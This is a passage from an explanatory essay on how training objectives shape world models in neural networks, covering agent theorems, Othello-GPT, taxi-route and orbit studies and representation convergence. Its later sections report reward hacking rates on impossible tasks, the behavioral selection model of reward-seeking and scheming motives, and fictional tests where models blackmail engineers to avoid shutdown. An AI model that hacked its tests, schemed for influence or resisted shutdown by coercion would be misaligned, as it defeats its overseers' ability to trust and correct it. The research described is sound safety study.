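A small share of new material can be enough to make the distinction worth keeping. Suppose the context about the window makes up 1% of the old training predictions and half of the new ones. With a penalty of 0.01 per bit, the distinction becomes worth keeping once the new material is about 1.8% of the mixture. The formula treats the old and new training as blended, so a distinction that the old material supports never disappears completely. In practice, developers usually do the new training after the old, and it can then overwrite what the model learned earlier.

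The paper tests the idea on brackets in the programming language Lisp, where every opening bracket needs a matching closing one. In the first experiment, the extra training material labelled pieces of code as balanced or unbalanced. The small transformers' loss in predicting the label was 25.6 with none of this material and 0.19 with the full amount. Next, a simulated population of training recipes reproduced according to how well their models did on this test, and the average share of labelled material rose from 0.46 to 0.92. This is weak evidence that selection can bring out a hidden ability, because the extra material contained the same labels that the models had to predict in the test.

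The second experiment used no labels. The recipes differed only in the share of training code that kept its brackets. The test compared how well a model predicted real code and the same code with its brackets shuffled. Models trained without brackets predicted both about equally well, with a difference in loss of −0.002. The difference was 0.46 in favor of real code when a tenth of the training code had brackets, and 0.78 when all of it did. Over 25 generations, selection on this test raised the average share of training code with brackets from 0.47 to 0.89.

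So selection among recipes can favour a distinction that no one labelled in training. What the models learned is less certain, because shuffling the brackets also breaks local patterns, such as the opening bracket that normally comes before a function's name. A model could produce some of the difference in score by detecting these patterns, without counting how many brackets are still open.

The result for lineages also requires stable tasks and aims, and the paper acknowledges that the commercial market may not provide them. The theorem for a single model does not depend on the market, so the case is stronger for training than for selection among lineages.

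### Agents with long goals

Agents are scored on how they act, not just on how well they predict text. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent action needs no internal model, since the world is its own best model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that this cannot be entirely right for agents that can achieve a wide enough range of long goals.

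They assume an environment with a finite number of states, each reachable from every other. The agent always sees the current state and has at least two actions. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P. Here a world model is an estimate of all these probabilities.

A goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth, n, is the number of steps. The agent's failure rate, δ, measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. If the best agent would achieve a goal 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must achieve it at least 72% of the time. An agent that meets this standard for every goal up to depth n must act in a way that reveals each probability to within

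√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

An experimenter can extract a probability from an agent by offering it a choice between two incompatible goals. Suppose a door opens on 30% of pushes. The agent must push it ten times, and its first action commits it to either the goal that the door opens at most r times or the goal that it opens more than r times. The door opens at most twice with probability 0.38, so when r is 2, the agent should bet on more than two openings. It opens at most three times with probability 0.65, so when r is 3, the agent should switch to betting on at most three. An experimenter who sees a perfect agent switch at 3 can infer that the door opens on between 26% and 36% of pushes. With 100 pushes, the range would be about one percentage point wide.

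An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, but only when the two bets are almost equally good. For example, an agent with a failure rate of 0.4 may already switch when r is 2, because a 38% chance is more than three-fifths of a 62% chance.

The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. For an agent with a failure rate of 0.1, the largest possible errors are as follows.

| True probability | Depth 100 | Depth 1,000 | Depth 10,000 |
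|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.069 | 0.022 | 0.007 |
| 0.001 | 0.0047 | 0.0015 | 0.0005 |

At a depth of 100, the possible error for an event that happens once in a thousand tries is nearly five times the event's probability. An agent that treats the event as impossible can still meet the standard.

Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover them. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents became able to handle deeper goals, roughly as the theorem predicts. The theorem's assumptions may therefore be stricter than necessary, at least in simple environments.

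### Why one-step goals reveal so little

The theorem has an important exception for agents that pursue only goals they must reach with their very next action. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's choices need not reveal anything useful about the probabilities, because it only has to identify the action most likely to work. If pushing is more likely to work than pulling, the agent pushes, whether the chances are 90% and 10% or 30% and 29%.

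Small differences between methods matter more when a goal takes more steps. Suppose one method works 90% of the time and another 88%. An agent that picks the worse method for a single step loses about 2% of its chance of success. If it must succeed ten times in a row, it loses 20%, and if it must succeed fifty times, it loses 67%. A failure rate of 0.1 therefore allows it to confuse the two methods when the goal takes one step, but not when it takes ten or fifty.

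This exception doesn't apply to language models, even though they predict only one token at a time, because they are scored differently. An agent with a one-step goal is scored only on which action it chooses, so it doesn't need to know how much better that action is than the others. A language model is scored on the probabilities it gives, and its loss rises if it gives 0.8 when the true probability is 0.9, so even a one-step task can require detailed knowledge. When only choices are graded, tasks must be longer to require the same precision.

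### What it means to contain a world model

Richens and colleagues derive the world model from the agent's policy, the rule that gives its action for every goal and situation, without looking inside the agent. "Contain" means that anyone who could observe the agent's actions for enough goals and situations could work out the probabilities. Their result goes further than Conant and Ashby's theorem, which a constant response can satisfy, because a constant response would fail many of the goals they consider.

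But it does not follow that the agent uses a model to plan. A printed table could list the right bet for every value of r in the game with the door. Someone could recover the door's probability from the table, even though it performs no calculation and has no part that stands for the door. Richens and colleagues likewise claim only that the information exists, not that the agent uses it, and they make no deeper claims about what the agent knows.

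A network's activations determine its policy, so they must contain the information in some form. That information could be spread across many separate habits or held in one structure that serves many tasks, and only the single structure would be a world model in the sense used here. The number of possible goals grows enormously with depth, so a table covering every goal is impractical and a reusable model is more likely. This is a reason to look for such a model in trained networks, but it is a weaker conclusion than the theorem's title may suggest.

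The deep goals in the proof also require less planning than one might expect. The agent must return to the same place and repeat the same action many times. After the first choice, the only judgement it needs is how to get back. Success therefore shows precise knowledge of one probability at a time, but doesn't show that the agent can combine many facts into a plan.

### When the agent cannot see everything

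Real agents rarely see the full state of their environment. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that see only part of this state and choose partly at random, provided their failure rate is below one half. Above that limit, an agent could toss a coin to choose between the two bets, and its choices would reveal nothing.

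The extension covers even an environment where every state looks the same. Cifuentes explains that the goals still refer to the true states. An agent that cannot tell the states apart can wander at random and will eventually push the door ten times, perhaps without realising it. It has to know the odds of the door opening to place its first bet, but not where the door is. A penalty for taking too long might invalidate the result, because wandering would no longer be the best strategy.

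The theorem also fails if the goals refer only to what the agent can observe. If everything looks the same, any behaviour achieves these goals equally well, and the agent's choices reveal nothing about the world. The extension therefore applies to a score based on facts the agent cannot see, such as whether a patient recovered after the conversation ended, but not to a score based only on what appears on the screen.

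*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) instead tests agents with bets on their own future observations. If an agent bets nearly as well as possible, its memory must distinguish histories that lead to clearly different odds. An agent that loses at most 5% of its best possible chance of winning a bet can choose the wrong side at most 5.6% of the time when the odds are 90 to 10. When the odds are 55 to 45, it can be wrong up to 27.5% of the time, so nearly even bets require little knowledge. The results require only good average performance, but they cover only the distinctions that the bets test.

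An agent may also not know which of several environments it is in. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) considers environments that require different actions in states that look identical. For example, a delivery robot might have to turn left at a junction in one building and right at an identical-looking junction in another. To do well in both, it must remember something from on the way that tells the buildings apart. If it always reaches the junction and loses no more than about a tenth of the value of the correct turn there, the contents of its memory in the two buildings can overlap by at most about a fifth.

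If the same turn works in both buildings, the robot does not need to tell them apart, even if they differ in every other way. Yamin and colleagues also give conditions under which someone could recover from the robot's memory how each building works. But they have to assume that the memory already predicts the results of a range of test goals, which comes close to assuming the conclusion.

### Knowledge in pieces

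Agents are usually good at some goals and bad at others, so it is unrealistic to assume a single failure rate for all goals. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if an imperfect agent always chooses the same action for a given state and goal, no limit below 100% on its failure rate can hold for goals of every depth. A small weakness may hardly matter in a short task, but some long enough goal will depend on it so heavily that the agent almost always fails.

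They propose to certify an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. This suits tasks that depend on a few critical steps, such as logging in to a website or submitting an order. An agent may have a completely wrong picture of the rest of the site and still buy the right item. For an event with probability 0.3, a failure rate of 0.1 and a depth of 100, they bound the error at 0.032, compared with 0.069 in the earlier theorem. Their bound is looser than the earlier one for very deep goals, because the part that comes from the agent's failures does not shrink with depth.

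The procedure requires the true probability as an input and checks whether the agent's choices are consistent with it. A developer can therefore use the procedure to audit an agent in a simulator with known rules, but not to learn from the agent about an environment that nobody understands.

### Breadth and depth of scoring

The breadth of tasks determines which distinctions a system must keep. Adding a new kind of task can force the system to separate states that it could previously merge. More practice on the old tasks won't do this if none of them requires telling those states apart. Greater depth requires an agent to know more precisely what its goals already depend on, because small errors multiply over many steps.

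For rare events, adding breadth is much more efficient than adding depth. With a failure rate of 0.1, goals of depth 520 are enough to guarantee that an agent knows a probability of 0.3 to within a tenth of its value. For a probability of 0.001, the same guarantee requires a depth of about 222,000. A developer would do better to build tests in which the rare event has already happened and the system must respond. In the example of the lighted window, raising the context's share of the score from 1% to 100% multiplies the penalty for merging by 100.

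An agent that must handle changes in its environment, and not only in its goals, also needs to know what causes what. Suppose a greenhouse's temperature and fan speed always change together. According to Richens and colleagues, an agent can pursue any goal in a fixed environment by knowing how such variables change jointly, without knowing which one drives the other. But if someone replaces the fan, the agent needs to know whether the fan was responding to the temperature or changing it. Richens and Everitt had earlier proved that agents able to adapt to enough changes of this kind must have learned a causal model. A developer can therefore test an agent on thousands of goals in one unchanging simulator without testing whether it has learned one.

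## World models found in trained networks

The theorems about scores imply that a trained network should keep the distinctions its score rewards and should be unreliable in situations the score did not cover. Researchers have checked this most thoroughly in small networks trained on games, taxi routes and orbits, where they know the true state of the world at every step. More recently, they have applied similar tests to large language models.

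Whether trained networks have world models depends partly on what counts as one. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) counts any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. Most successful networks meet that standard, but far fewer are likely to have a world model in the stricter sense of one reusable structure.

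### Two kinds of test

One way to test for a world model is to record the network's internal activity and train a probe, a small separate classifier, to read a known fact from it, such as whether a square on a game board is empty. An accurate probe shows that the activity carries the information, but the network may not use it. Researchers therefore also alter the activity so that the probe reads a different state, and check whether the network's output changes to match.

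Probes can mislead unless researchers also change the activity being probed and check how the model's output responds. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) examines a direction in the activity of the language model Llama-2-7B that seems to encode a person's birth year. It replaces the activity along that direction with another person's value and measures whether the model's answer moves to that person's decade. Probes fitted without regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme weights, tend to pick out features that fail such tests.

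The other kind of test uses only the network's behaviour. It checks whether the network responds in the same way to two histories that lead to the same state, and differently to histories that lead to different states. Checking only that each output is legal is a much weaker test. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a variant of Connect Four, in which players fill a grid of seven columns and a move is illegal only if its column is full. If the grid has 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random will pick a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Only a test on longer sequences of moves would show that the program stores nothing about the board.

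### Othello-GPT

Othello is a board game in which each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, which then changes colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from 20 million random legal games. They trained it only to predict the next move and never gave it the rules or showed it a board. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. The rate was only 0.02% when they excluded all games starting with a particular one of the four opening moves from the training data, so the network had not simply memorised games.

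A probe trained to read the board from the network's activity was wrong on 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. Li and colleagues then altered the activity so that the probe read one square differently, and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 for those made before the change. Altering the activity worked equally well for boards that no legal game could reach.

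Li and colleagues needed a nonlinear probe, because linear ones never got below 20% error. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the network encodes squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the perspective of the player about to move. A linear probe can read the board in those terms, and simple additions to the network's activity can control its moves. This encoding suits the training score, because which moves are legal depends on whose turn it is.

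Another version of Othello-GPT was trained on about 112,000 championship games, and 5.17% of its top predictions were illegal. When Vafa and colleagues tested its behaviour, it usually treated different openings differently even when they led to the same board, and it broke down immediately when they forced it to deviate from its top-ranked moves. The version trained on random games did well on both tests. The theory would predict this difference, because random games reach many positions that experts avoid. But there were also more than 100 times as many random games, so variety, quantity or both could explain the difference.

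### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues also trained transformers on directions between real taxi pick-up and drop-off points in Manhattan. Each example gave a start, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "east". The score again depended only on predicting the next item. One network learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest under randomly varied street lengths, and a third from random routes.

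In the behavioural tests, a state is the current intersection plus the destination. "Same state" in the table measures how well a network's predicted continuations agreed after two different routes to the same state. Some continuations should be possible from only one of two states, and "Different states" measures how many of these the network correctly separated. The last two columns give the share of journeys that stayed valid when a random detour replaced the network's chosen turn 1% or 10% of the time.

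| Training routes | Next turn legal | Location read by probe | Same state | Different states | Valid with 1% detours | Valid with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% | 69% | 8% |
| Shortest, varied lengths | about 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% | 52% | 3% |
| Random | about 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% | 99% | 100% |

Without detours, the first network gave valid directions 99% of the time and nearly always found the shortest route. Its training routes averaged just under 40 turns, so at the 1% rate about a third of journeys would include a detour, and about a third failed. A single detour therefore seems to have usually been enough to make a journey fail.

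This fits the theory well. A shortest route never includes a wrong turn followed by a recovery, so the training loss did not determine how the first network behaved after a detour. Random routes include all sorts of turns, and the network trained on them coped even when detours replaced half of its choices. That network also had more weights and more data than the first, but the variety of turns in its training routes probably mattered more than size. The network trained on varied shortest routes was just as large as the one trained on random routes and had far more data than the first, yet it coped no better with detours than the first did.

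The network trained on random routes still lacked a coherent map. Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the streets implied by 6,400 of its journeys and found streets running in physically impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. When they instead used journeys from the true map, with random errors added at the network's error rate, the reconstruction was much closer to Manhattan. The network's map was probably incoherent because training stopped slightly short of the lowest possible loss. A failure to score some distinctions in training cannot explain it, because random routes reward knowing the whole map.

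### Orbits without the force law

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained why with a gravitational force that weakens with the square of distance. Kepler's description is enough to predict an undisturbed orbit, but Newton's law also applies to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network trained to predict orbits would also learn Newton's law.

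"What Has a Foundation Model Found?" (Vafa et al., 2025) describes a transformer trained on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error. The researchers then trained it further to output the force on each planet. When they supplied the true force at 1% of points in our own solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. They also trained it further on thousands of other systems and searched for the formula that best fitted its outputs. The search found a different formula for each of five samples, and none resembled Newton's law. One made the force depend on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. The same search found the correct law when applied to a simple learner that received the true state of each system.

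In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to the data format. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own arbitrary code, so the network had to learn which bins were close together, and it did so only roughly. A linear readout recovered positions from the codes with an R² of 0.86, which makes it hard to calculate distances and even harder to calculate a force that depends on them.

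Liu and colleagues instead supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training to stop small errors from accumulating. A network given 100 past positions encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.998, and the force with an R² of about 0.9. When the network was given only two positions, R² was 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse. The longer history gave better predictions because noise in any single position has little effect on an ellipse fitted to many of them.

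The score therefore favoured Kepler's description, and Liu and colleagues obtained Newton's by restricting the network's input. The force law would have an advantage if a passing star disturbed the orbit, but no training example included such a disturbance. The evidence for both descriptions comes from linear probes, so it does not show whether the network uses the force to predict the next position or merely encodes it.

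### What the Othello networks can reuse

Vafa and colleagues also tested whether Othello networks could use the board to learn a new task. They gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained a copy of the network on 100 labelled examples. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels. If a network organises games by board, it should give the same label to games that reach the same position. The transformer first trained on Othello scored 0.70 for this consistency, where 1 is perfect, and one that started from random weights scored 0.71.

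The trained network was more likely to confuse two different boards if they allowed the same next moves. Some networks trained to draw the board also made mistakes that left the set of legal moves correct. This is close to what *Task Ecologies* predicts, because the next-move score depends only on which moves are available. A transformer can also reread the whole list of moves at each step, so it need not carry a complete board forward. Rereading cannot be the full explanation, though, because recurrent networks showed the same tendency, and they must carry everything forward in a fixed memory.

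Training on Othello helped the network with other questions about the board. When Vafa and colleagues trained networks to identify which colour had more discs, the transformer already trained on Othello reached 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for one trained from scratch. Othello-GPT has an internal representation of the board that researchers can read and alter, but it does not automatically rely on that representation when it learns from a few examples.

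### Current language models and agents

Studies of language models have found a similar gap between encoding a state and using it. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) assigned an arbitrary word to each cell of a four-by-four grid and gave models the words visited on a random walk. The models' internal activity came to reflect the grid's layout. The models then saw a few examples of a rule, such as moving one or two steps in some direction, and had to apply it to other words. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, were right about 40% of the time. For a one-step rule, guessing among a word's neighbours would be right about a third of the time.

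These models had not been trained on that particular grid, so they had built the representation from the prompt alone. They mostly lacked a way to apply it to the new task, though the grid was also less clear in their activity while they processed the examples of the rule. A follow-up, *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), adapted the task and found that worked examples can lead models to use such a layout.

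*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) decoded a rough map from the activity of an agent moving around a grid. The experimenters then replaced activity in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, with activity from a run in which the agent or its goal was somewhere else and a different move was best. But the model's chosen move did not change in any of 456 trials.

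This negative result is weak evidence that the map has no effect on the agent's actions, because the experimenters changed only one layer at a time. In Othello-GPT, the layer after an altered one could restore the original board from information elsewhere in the network, so Li and colleagues had to alter several layers in succession.

Other interventions have succeeded. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) studied spatial reasoning in models such as Qwen2.5-7B. Replacing activity in the middle layers with activity from a different spatial state shifted the answers towards that state. Removing the most important spatial features reduced accuracy by 29% on questions about orientation and by 14.5% on tasks that required following a series of spatial instructions. Removing unrelated features had almost no effect. The models clearly used the spatial features, but they kept much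 of their performance without them. *Uncovering and Shaping the Latent Representation of 3D Scene Topology* (2026) also used interventions to argue that a model trained on images and text uses its internal representation of a scene's layout.

Developers can also directly score a language model on how well it predicts changes in an environment. *From Word to World* (2025) describes models fine-tuned to predict what a text-based environment returns after each action. Experimenters generated whole sequences of actions inside the model's simulation, then tried them in the real environment. In the structured environments ALFWorld, SciWorld and TextWorld, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 model achieved consistency ratios of 96%, 91% and 92%, respectively. In more open-ended environments, its simulations tended to drift from reality because the possible outcomes were too varied.

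### Whether models converge on one representation

If many kinds of score reward tracking the same world, different networks might come to represent it in the same way. Huh and colleagues proposed this in 2024 as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They argued that broader tasks, greater capacity and a preference for simplicity push networks towards a shared statistical model of reality. Their main evidence was that more capable language models had representations of captions that more closely resembled vision models' representations of the matching images.

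*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that two features of larger networks inflate the similarity measured in such comparisons. Wider layers can look similar by chance when the sample of items is small. Deeper networks offer more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers usually report the best-matching pair, whose score is partly luck, as is the top score among many noisy checkpoints. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled which image went with which caption and counted only the similarity that exceeded what shuffled pairs produced.

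Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairings of language and vision models, using 1,024 images with matching text. Linear CKA, a common measure of overall similarity, had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's ability before the correction and 0.45 afterwards. The correlation stayed near 0.85 for a measure of whether two models agree on each item's ten nearest neighbours. The models did not agree on the distances between those neighbours. The researchers concluded that networks converge on which items are close to each other, but found little evidence that they converge on an overall geometry.

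*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objected that this comparison mixed two differences, because the neighbour test was local and ignored distances, whereas the overall measures were global and depended on them. The paper therefore introduced a global test that ignores distances. For each model, the test finds the shortest set of links that connects all the items, then counts the links that two models share. More capable models were more alike on this test too, but the trend faded when the test also required distances to match.

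The combined results support a weaker form of the hypothesis, in which models converge on how items are related but not on the exact distances between them. The theory of task ecologies gives little reason to expect matching distances, because a score constrains a network's predictions, and many internal arrangements can produce the same predictions. Agreement between models also doesn't establish accuracy, since two networks trained on text and images that omit the same facts could agree closely and have the same gaps.

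### Whether the failures carry over to broadly trained models

A natural reply to the taxi and orbit results is that these networks saw only one kind of data, while a large language model learns from text about almost everything. Learning Newton's law would barely lower the loss of a network trained only to continue undisturbed orbits, but a language model that could not reproduce the law would predict the text of physics textbooks less accurately.

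The small studies partly support this reply, since the networks trained on random games and random routes behaved most coherently. The design of the network also matters. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) returned to the taxi task with transformers of 48 narrow layers, while the smaller networks used by Vafa and colleagues had 12 wider ones. The extra depth improved results substantially, probably because tracking a position takes many calculations in sequence. Extra width made little difference. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) used the same benchmark to test training networks to predict several steps ahead. Some of the original incoherence was therefore due to the particular networks used, not to a limit on what networks can learn from prediction.

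But broad training has not always been enough. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues gave language models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a complete set of clues. Yet when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave different answers about which further clues were allowed, scoring only 0.21 out of 1 for consistency.

In 2025, Vafa and colleagues gave three reasoning models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the positions of a planet and ten values of the force on it, and asked them to predict the remaining values without telling them that the values were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. The models' training data certainly included Newton's law, so they probably failed to recognise that it applied. The test covered only five solar systems, and the models had to list hundreds of predictions in text, which is a poor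 test of what they could work out with a calculator.

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) tests behaviour more broadly. People and AI models explored 43 unfamiliar grid worlds, then had to fill in missing frames, notice changes in the rules, and plan. The 517 human participants did better than five leading reasoning models in every environment and on every type of task. The models' results varied with the wording of the prompt, but the gap remained large with every wording tried. The strongest current models are far more capable than those tested, which date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the gap today is unknown. The benchmark is still a better guide to broadly trained models than the taxi networks are, because it tests whether models can learn the rules of an unfamiliar world.

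## When high scores come from tracking the evaluator

Researchers scored the Othello and taxi networks by comparing each prediction with a recorded move, so the networks could do well only by predicting moves. Language models are often scored by a judge, which may be a person, another model or an automatic check. The judge is then part of the model's environment, just as the task is. A model under pressure to represent whatever affects its score may therefore learn what the judge checks, and this can raise its score more than learning more about the task would.

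Suppose a coding model can solve 60% of its training problems, and the automatic tests pass every correct program and a tenth of the wrong ones. If the model does its best, it scores 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64. If it also learns which errors the tests miss and gets half of its wrong programs past them, it scores 0.8. Without that knowledge, it would have to solve about 78% of the problems to reach the same score. For a model that already solves 95%, the same knowledge adds only 0.02. The pressure to learn about the evaluator is therefore strongest when the tasks are too hard for the model.

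### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the people who set the score did not want. A standard example is a program that recognises its test inputs and returns the expected answers without calculating anything. GPT-4o's flattery was another example, because it won approval without helping anyone.

Developers can measure reward hacking by setting problems with no honest solution, so that any pass must be a hack. Anthropic did this for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the spring of 2026. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the company's report, the model hacked 37.5% of impossible coding problems, and 20% when the prompt told it not to. The figures for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, were 45% and 37.5%. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, Mythos Preview hacked 13.3% of the time, and 3.8% when told not to.

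These rates overstate how often the models hack ordinary problems, which they can often solve honestly. The effect of telling the models not to hack is more informative, because the instruction can help only if a model can tell a hack from a solution. Many of the hacks without it therefore did not come from misunderstanding the task. But Opus 4.6 hacked the screen tasks more often with the instruction (31.6%) than without it (24%), so the instruction doesn't reliably reduce hacking.

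Impossible problems also show how training can spread a hack. GRPO compares a group of answers to the same question. If one answer in eight passes by a hack and the other seven fail, the hack receives an advantage of about 2.65, so the update strongly favours it. When all the answers score the same, the update favours none of them, so a hack must turn up by chance before training can reinforce it.

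### From behaviour to influence

An AI system that hacks its tests might want a high score, or it might only have picked up a habit that happened to work. In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed the behavioral selection model for reasoning about such motives. It is a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects.

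1. A cognitive pattern, meaning some computation inside the model, makes certain actions more likely in certain contexts.
2. The actions affect how many tests the program passes and how a reward model (a network trained to grade answers) rates it.
3. These two results add up to the reward.
4. Training strengthens the patterns that led to highly rewarded actions.
5. Patterns that are strong at the end of training influence what the model does in deployment, when people put it to work.
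6. That influence has further effects on the world, such as money earned, research completed or power gained.

Estimating a pattern's behavioural fitness means working out which actions it would produce and tracing how far those actions increase its influence in deployment. A motive is a pattern that favours whatever actions the model expects to bring about some result, so even a tendency to close every open bracket is a motive. The term is used only to predict behaviour and implies nothing about feelings.

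One can often judge the fitness of a capable model's motive from where its goal lies on the graph, without predicting particular actions. But how the model pursues the goal can still matter. Suppose a model wants a high number in the file where engineers record rewards. Training will strengthen this motive if the model gets the number by passing tests, but would not if the model edited the file without changing the reward that training uses.

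Mallen and Shlegeris identify three kinds of motive that can all reach the highest possible fitness. A fitness-seeker wants selection itself or something that directly causes it, such as reward. A schemer wants something that selection leads to, such as long-term power, and earns high scores to keep the influence it needs to get there. The third kind is a patchwork of narrower motives, such as passing tests when writing code and pleasing the reader when chatting, which together produce high scores everywhere in training. They mention a model at Anthropic that cared about hacking rewards in coding tasks but behaved well in conversation.

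The motive that developers intend is usually less fit than fitness-seeking, scheming or a suitable patchwork of motives. If 2% of the tests wrongly require an incorrect program, a model that tries to write what its developers want can score at most 98%. A model with any of the other motives would pass the faulty tests too.

### Why good behaviour in training leaves the motive open

Suppose A and B are two possible motives for a model whose behaviour in training researchers have observed. By Bayes' rule, the odds between the motives after the observation are

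P(A | behaviour) / P(B | behaviour) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(behaviour | A) / P(behaviour | B)].

If both motives lead to the same behaviour, the last ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same, even after a million more training episodes of the same kind. The odds can change only in a situation where the motives lead to different actions.

| Motive | In training | When offered a high reward for conduct that would make developers remove it | In deployment, with nobody scoring |
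|---|---|---|---|
| Wants reward | Scores highly | Takes the reward | Probably acts as if training might still be going on |
| Wants influence in deployment | Scores highly | Declines | Tries to look worth keeping |
| Schemer | Scores highly | Probably declines | Seeks power that serves its long-term goal |
| Patchwork | Scores highly | Depends on its habits | Depends on which habits the situation triggers |

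In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) demonstrated a similar ambiguity about values. They trained models on documents discussing a specification of how the model should behave, then fine-tuned them identically. The models generalised to different values depending on the specification. The fine-tuning examples were therefore compatible with more than one set of values, and the earlier training determined which one the model adopted.

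If the motives are equally fit, we have to judge which is likelier on other grounds. Wanting reward is a simple goal that works in every context, whereas a schemer must also reason that high scores serve its real goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that training might weaken this extra step, because the answer is always to pursue the score. But there are far more possible long-term goals than ways of wanting reward, which some people take as a reason to expect schemers. One commenter replied that counting goals proves nothing without an account of which ones neural networks tend to learn. A patchwork needs no general goal, and it may be enough if developers use only a few kinds of reward.

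These arguments are hard to settle, and real training does not fully optimise behaviour, so Mallen and Shlegeris treat fitness as one strong influence among several. Much of current models' behaviour still reflects the text they learned from before any reward-based training, and a model punished early for a crude hack may never discover a subtle one that would be rewarded.

### What happens when developers select against bad motives

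Testing before release adds a second round of selection, so it changes which motives are most likely to survive. The offer in the table is what Redwood Research calls an honest test. Developers truthfully give a model control of its own reward inside a sealed environment and watch what it does. A model that cares only about reward should accept, even though developers may then retrain or discard it. The test works only if the model believes the offer, and it has little reason to trust people who could interrupt it at any moment.

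Such tests catch some motives more easily than others. In a hypothetical pool of 100 candidate models, 60 have the intended motive, 30 want reward and 10 want influence in deployment. If a test removes 90% of the reward-seekers and 10% of the influence-seekers, it leaves 60 models with the intended motive, 3 reward-seekers and 9 influence-seekers. The share of models with bad motives falls from 40% to about 17%, but the proportion of those models that seek influence rises from a quarter to three-quarters.

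Training on the test can be worse than only using it to choose between models. A reward-seeker might learn to disbelieve honest offers, and the developers would then lose their means of detecting it. Redwood Research describes a "triple bind" for a company whose training keeps producing bad motives. The company can release a model it knows is flawed, train away the warning signs, or fall behind its competitors.

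### The objection about reflection

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, praised the behavioral selection model but objected that it leaves out reflection, which Habryka expects to be among the main influences on the motives of powerful AI. A model that can think at length about its own aims may notice that they conflict and decide which to keep. For example, a model that favours both accuracy and praise might come to treat one of them as its real aim. Training rewarded the actions that each preference produced, but it may never have rewarded or punished any conclusion about which preference matters more, so tracing the causal links from actions to reward would not predict that conclusion.

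Mallen largely accepted this in a 2026 clarification, and said reflection might even be the dominant cause of AI motives. The clarification also gives more weight to culture. People learn many of their motives from one another, so natural selection among their ancestors does not explain those motives. AI models could learn motives this way too as they gain lasting memory and communicate more, although Mallen thought current models were too incoherent over long stretches of work for this to have gone far. Mallen still considers the original model useful in the short to medium term.

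The objection limits what anyone can infer from a score, but it applies to organisms too. Natural selection gave people curiosity and a desire for status, and those motives now lead them into careers that did not exist when they evolved. Pressure to persist does not determine what a reflective animal will do in new conditions, just as developer selection does not determine what a reflective model will do.

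### Training on cases that resemble the test

Anthropic has compared how training affects the behaviour it targets with how it affects other behaviour. It tests its models in fictional dilemmas where an unethical act, such as blackmailing an engineer, would help the model reach its goal or avoid shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce such behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4, which took the unethical option in 22% of cases across three of these tests.

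They first trained it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an AI assistant had behaved well. This lowered the rate only to 15%. They then produced new answers in which the assistant explained its ethical reasons to the user, and training on these lowered the rate to about 3%. Training on a larger set of these answers lowered it to about 1%.

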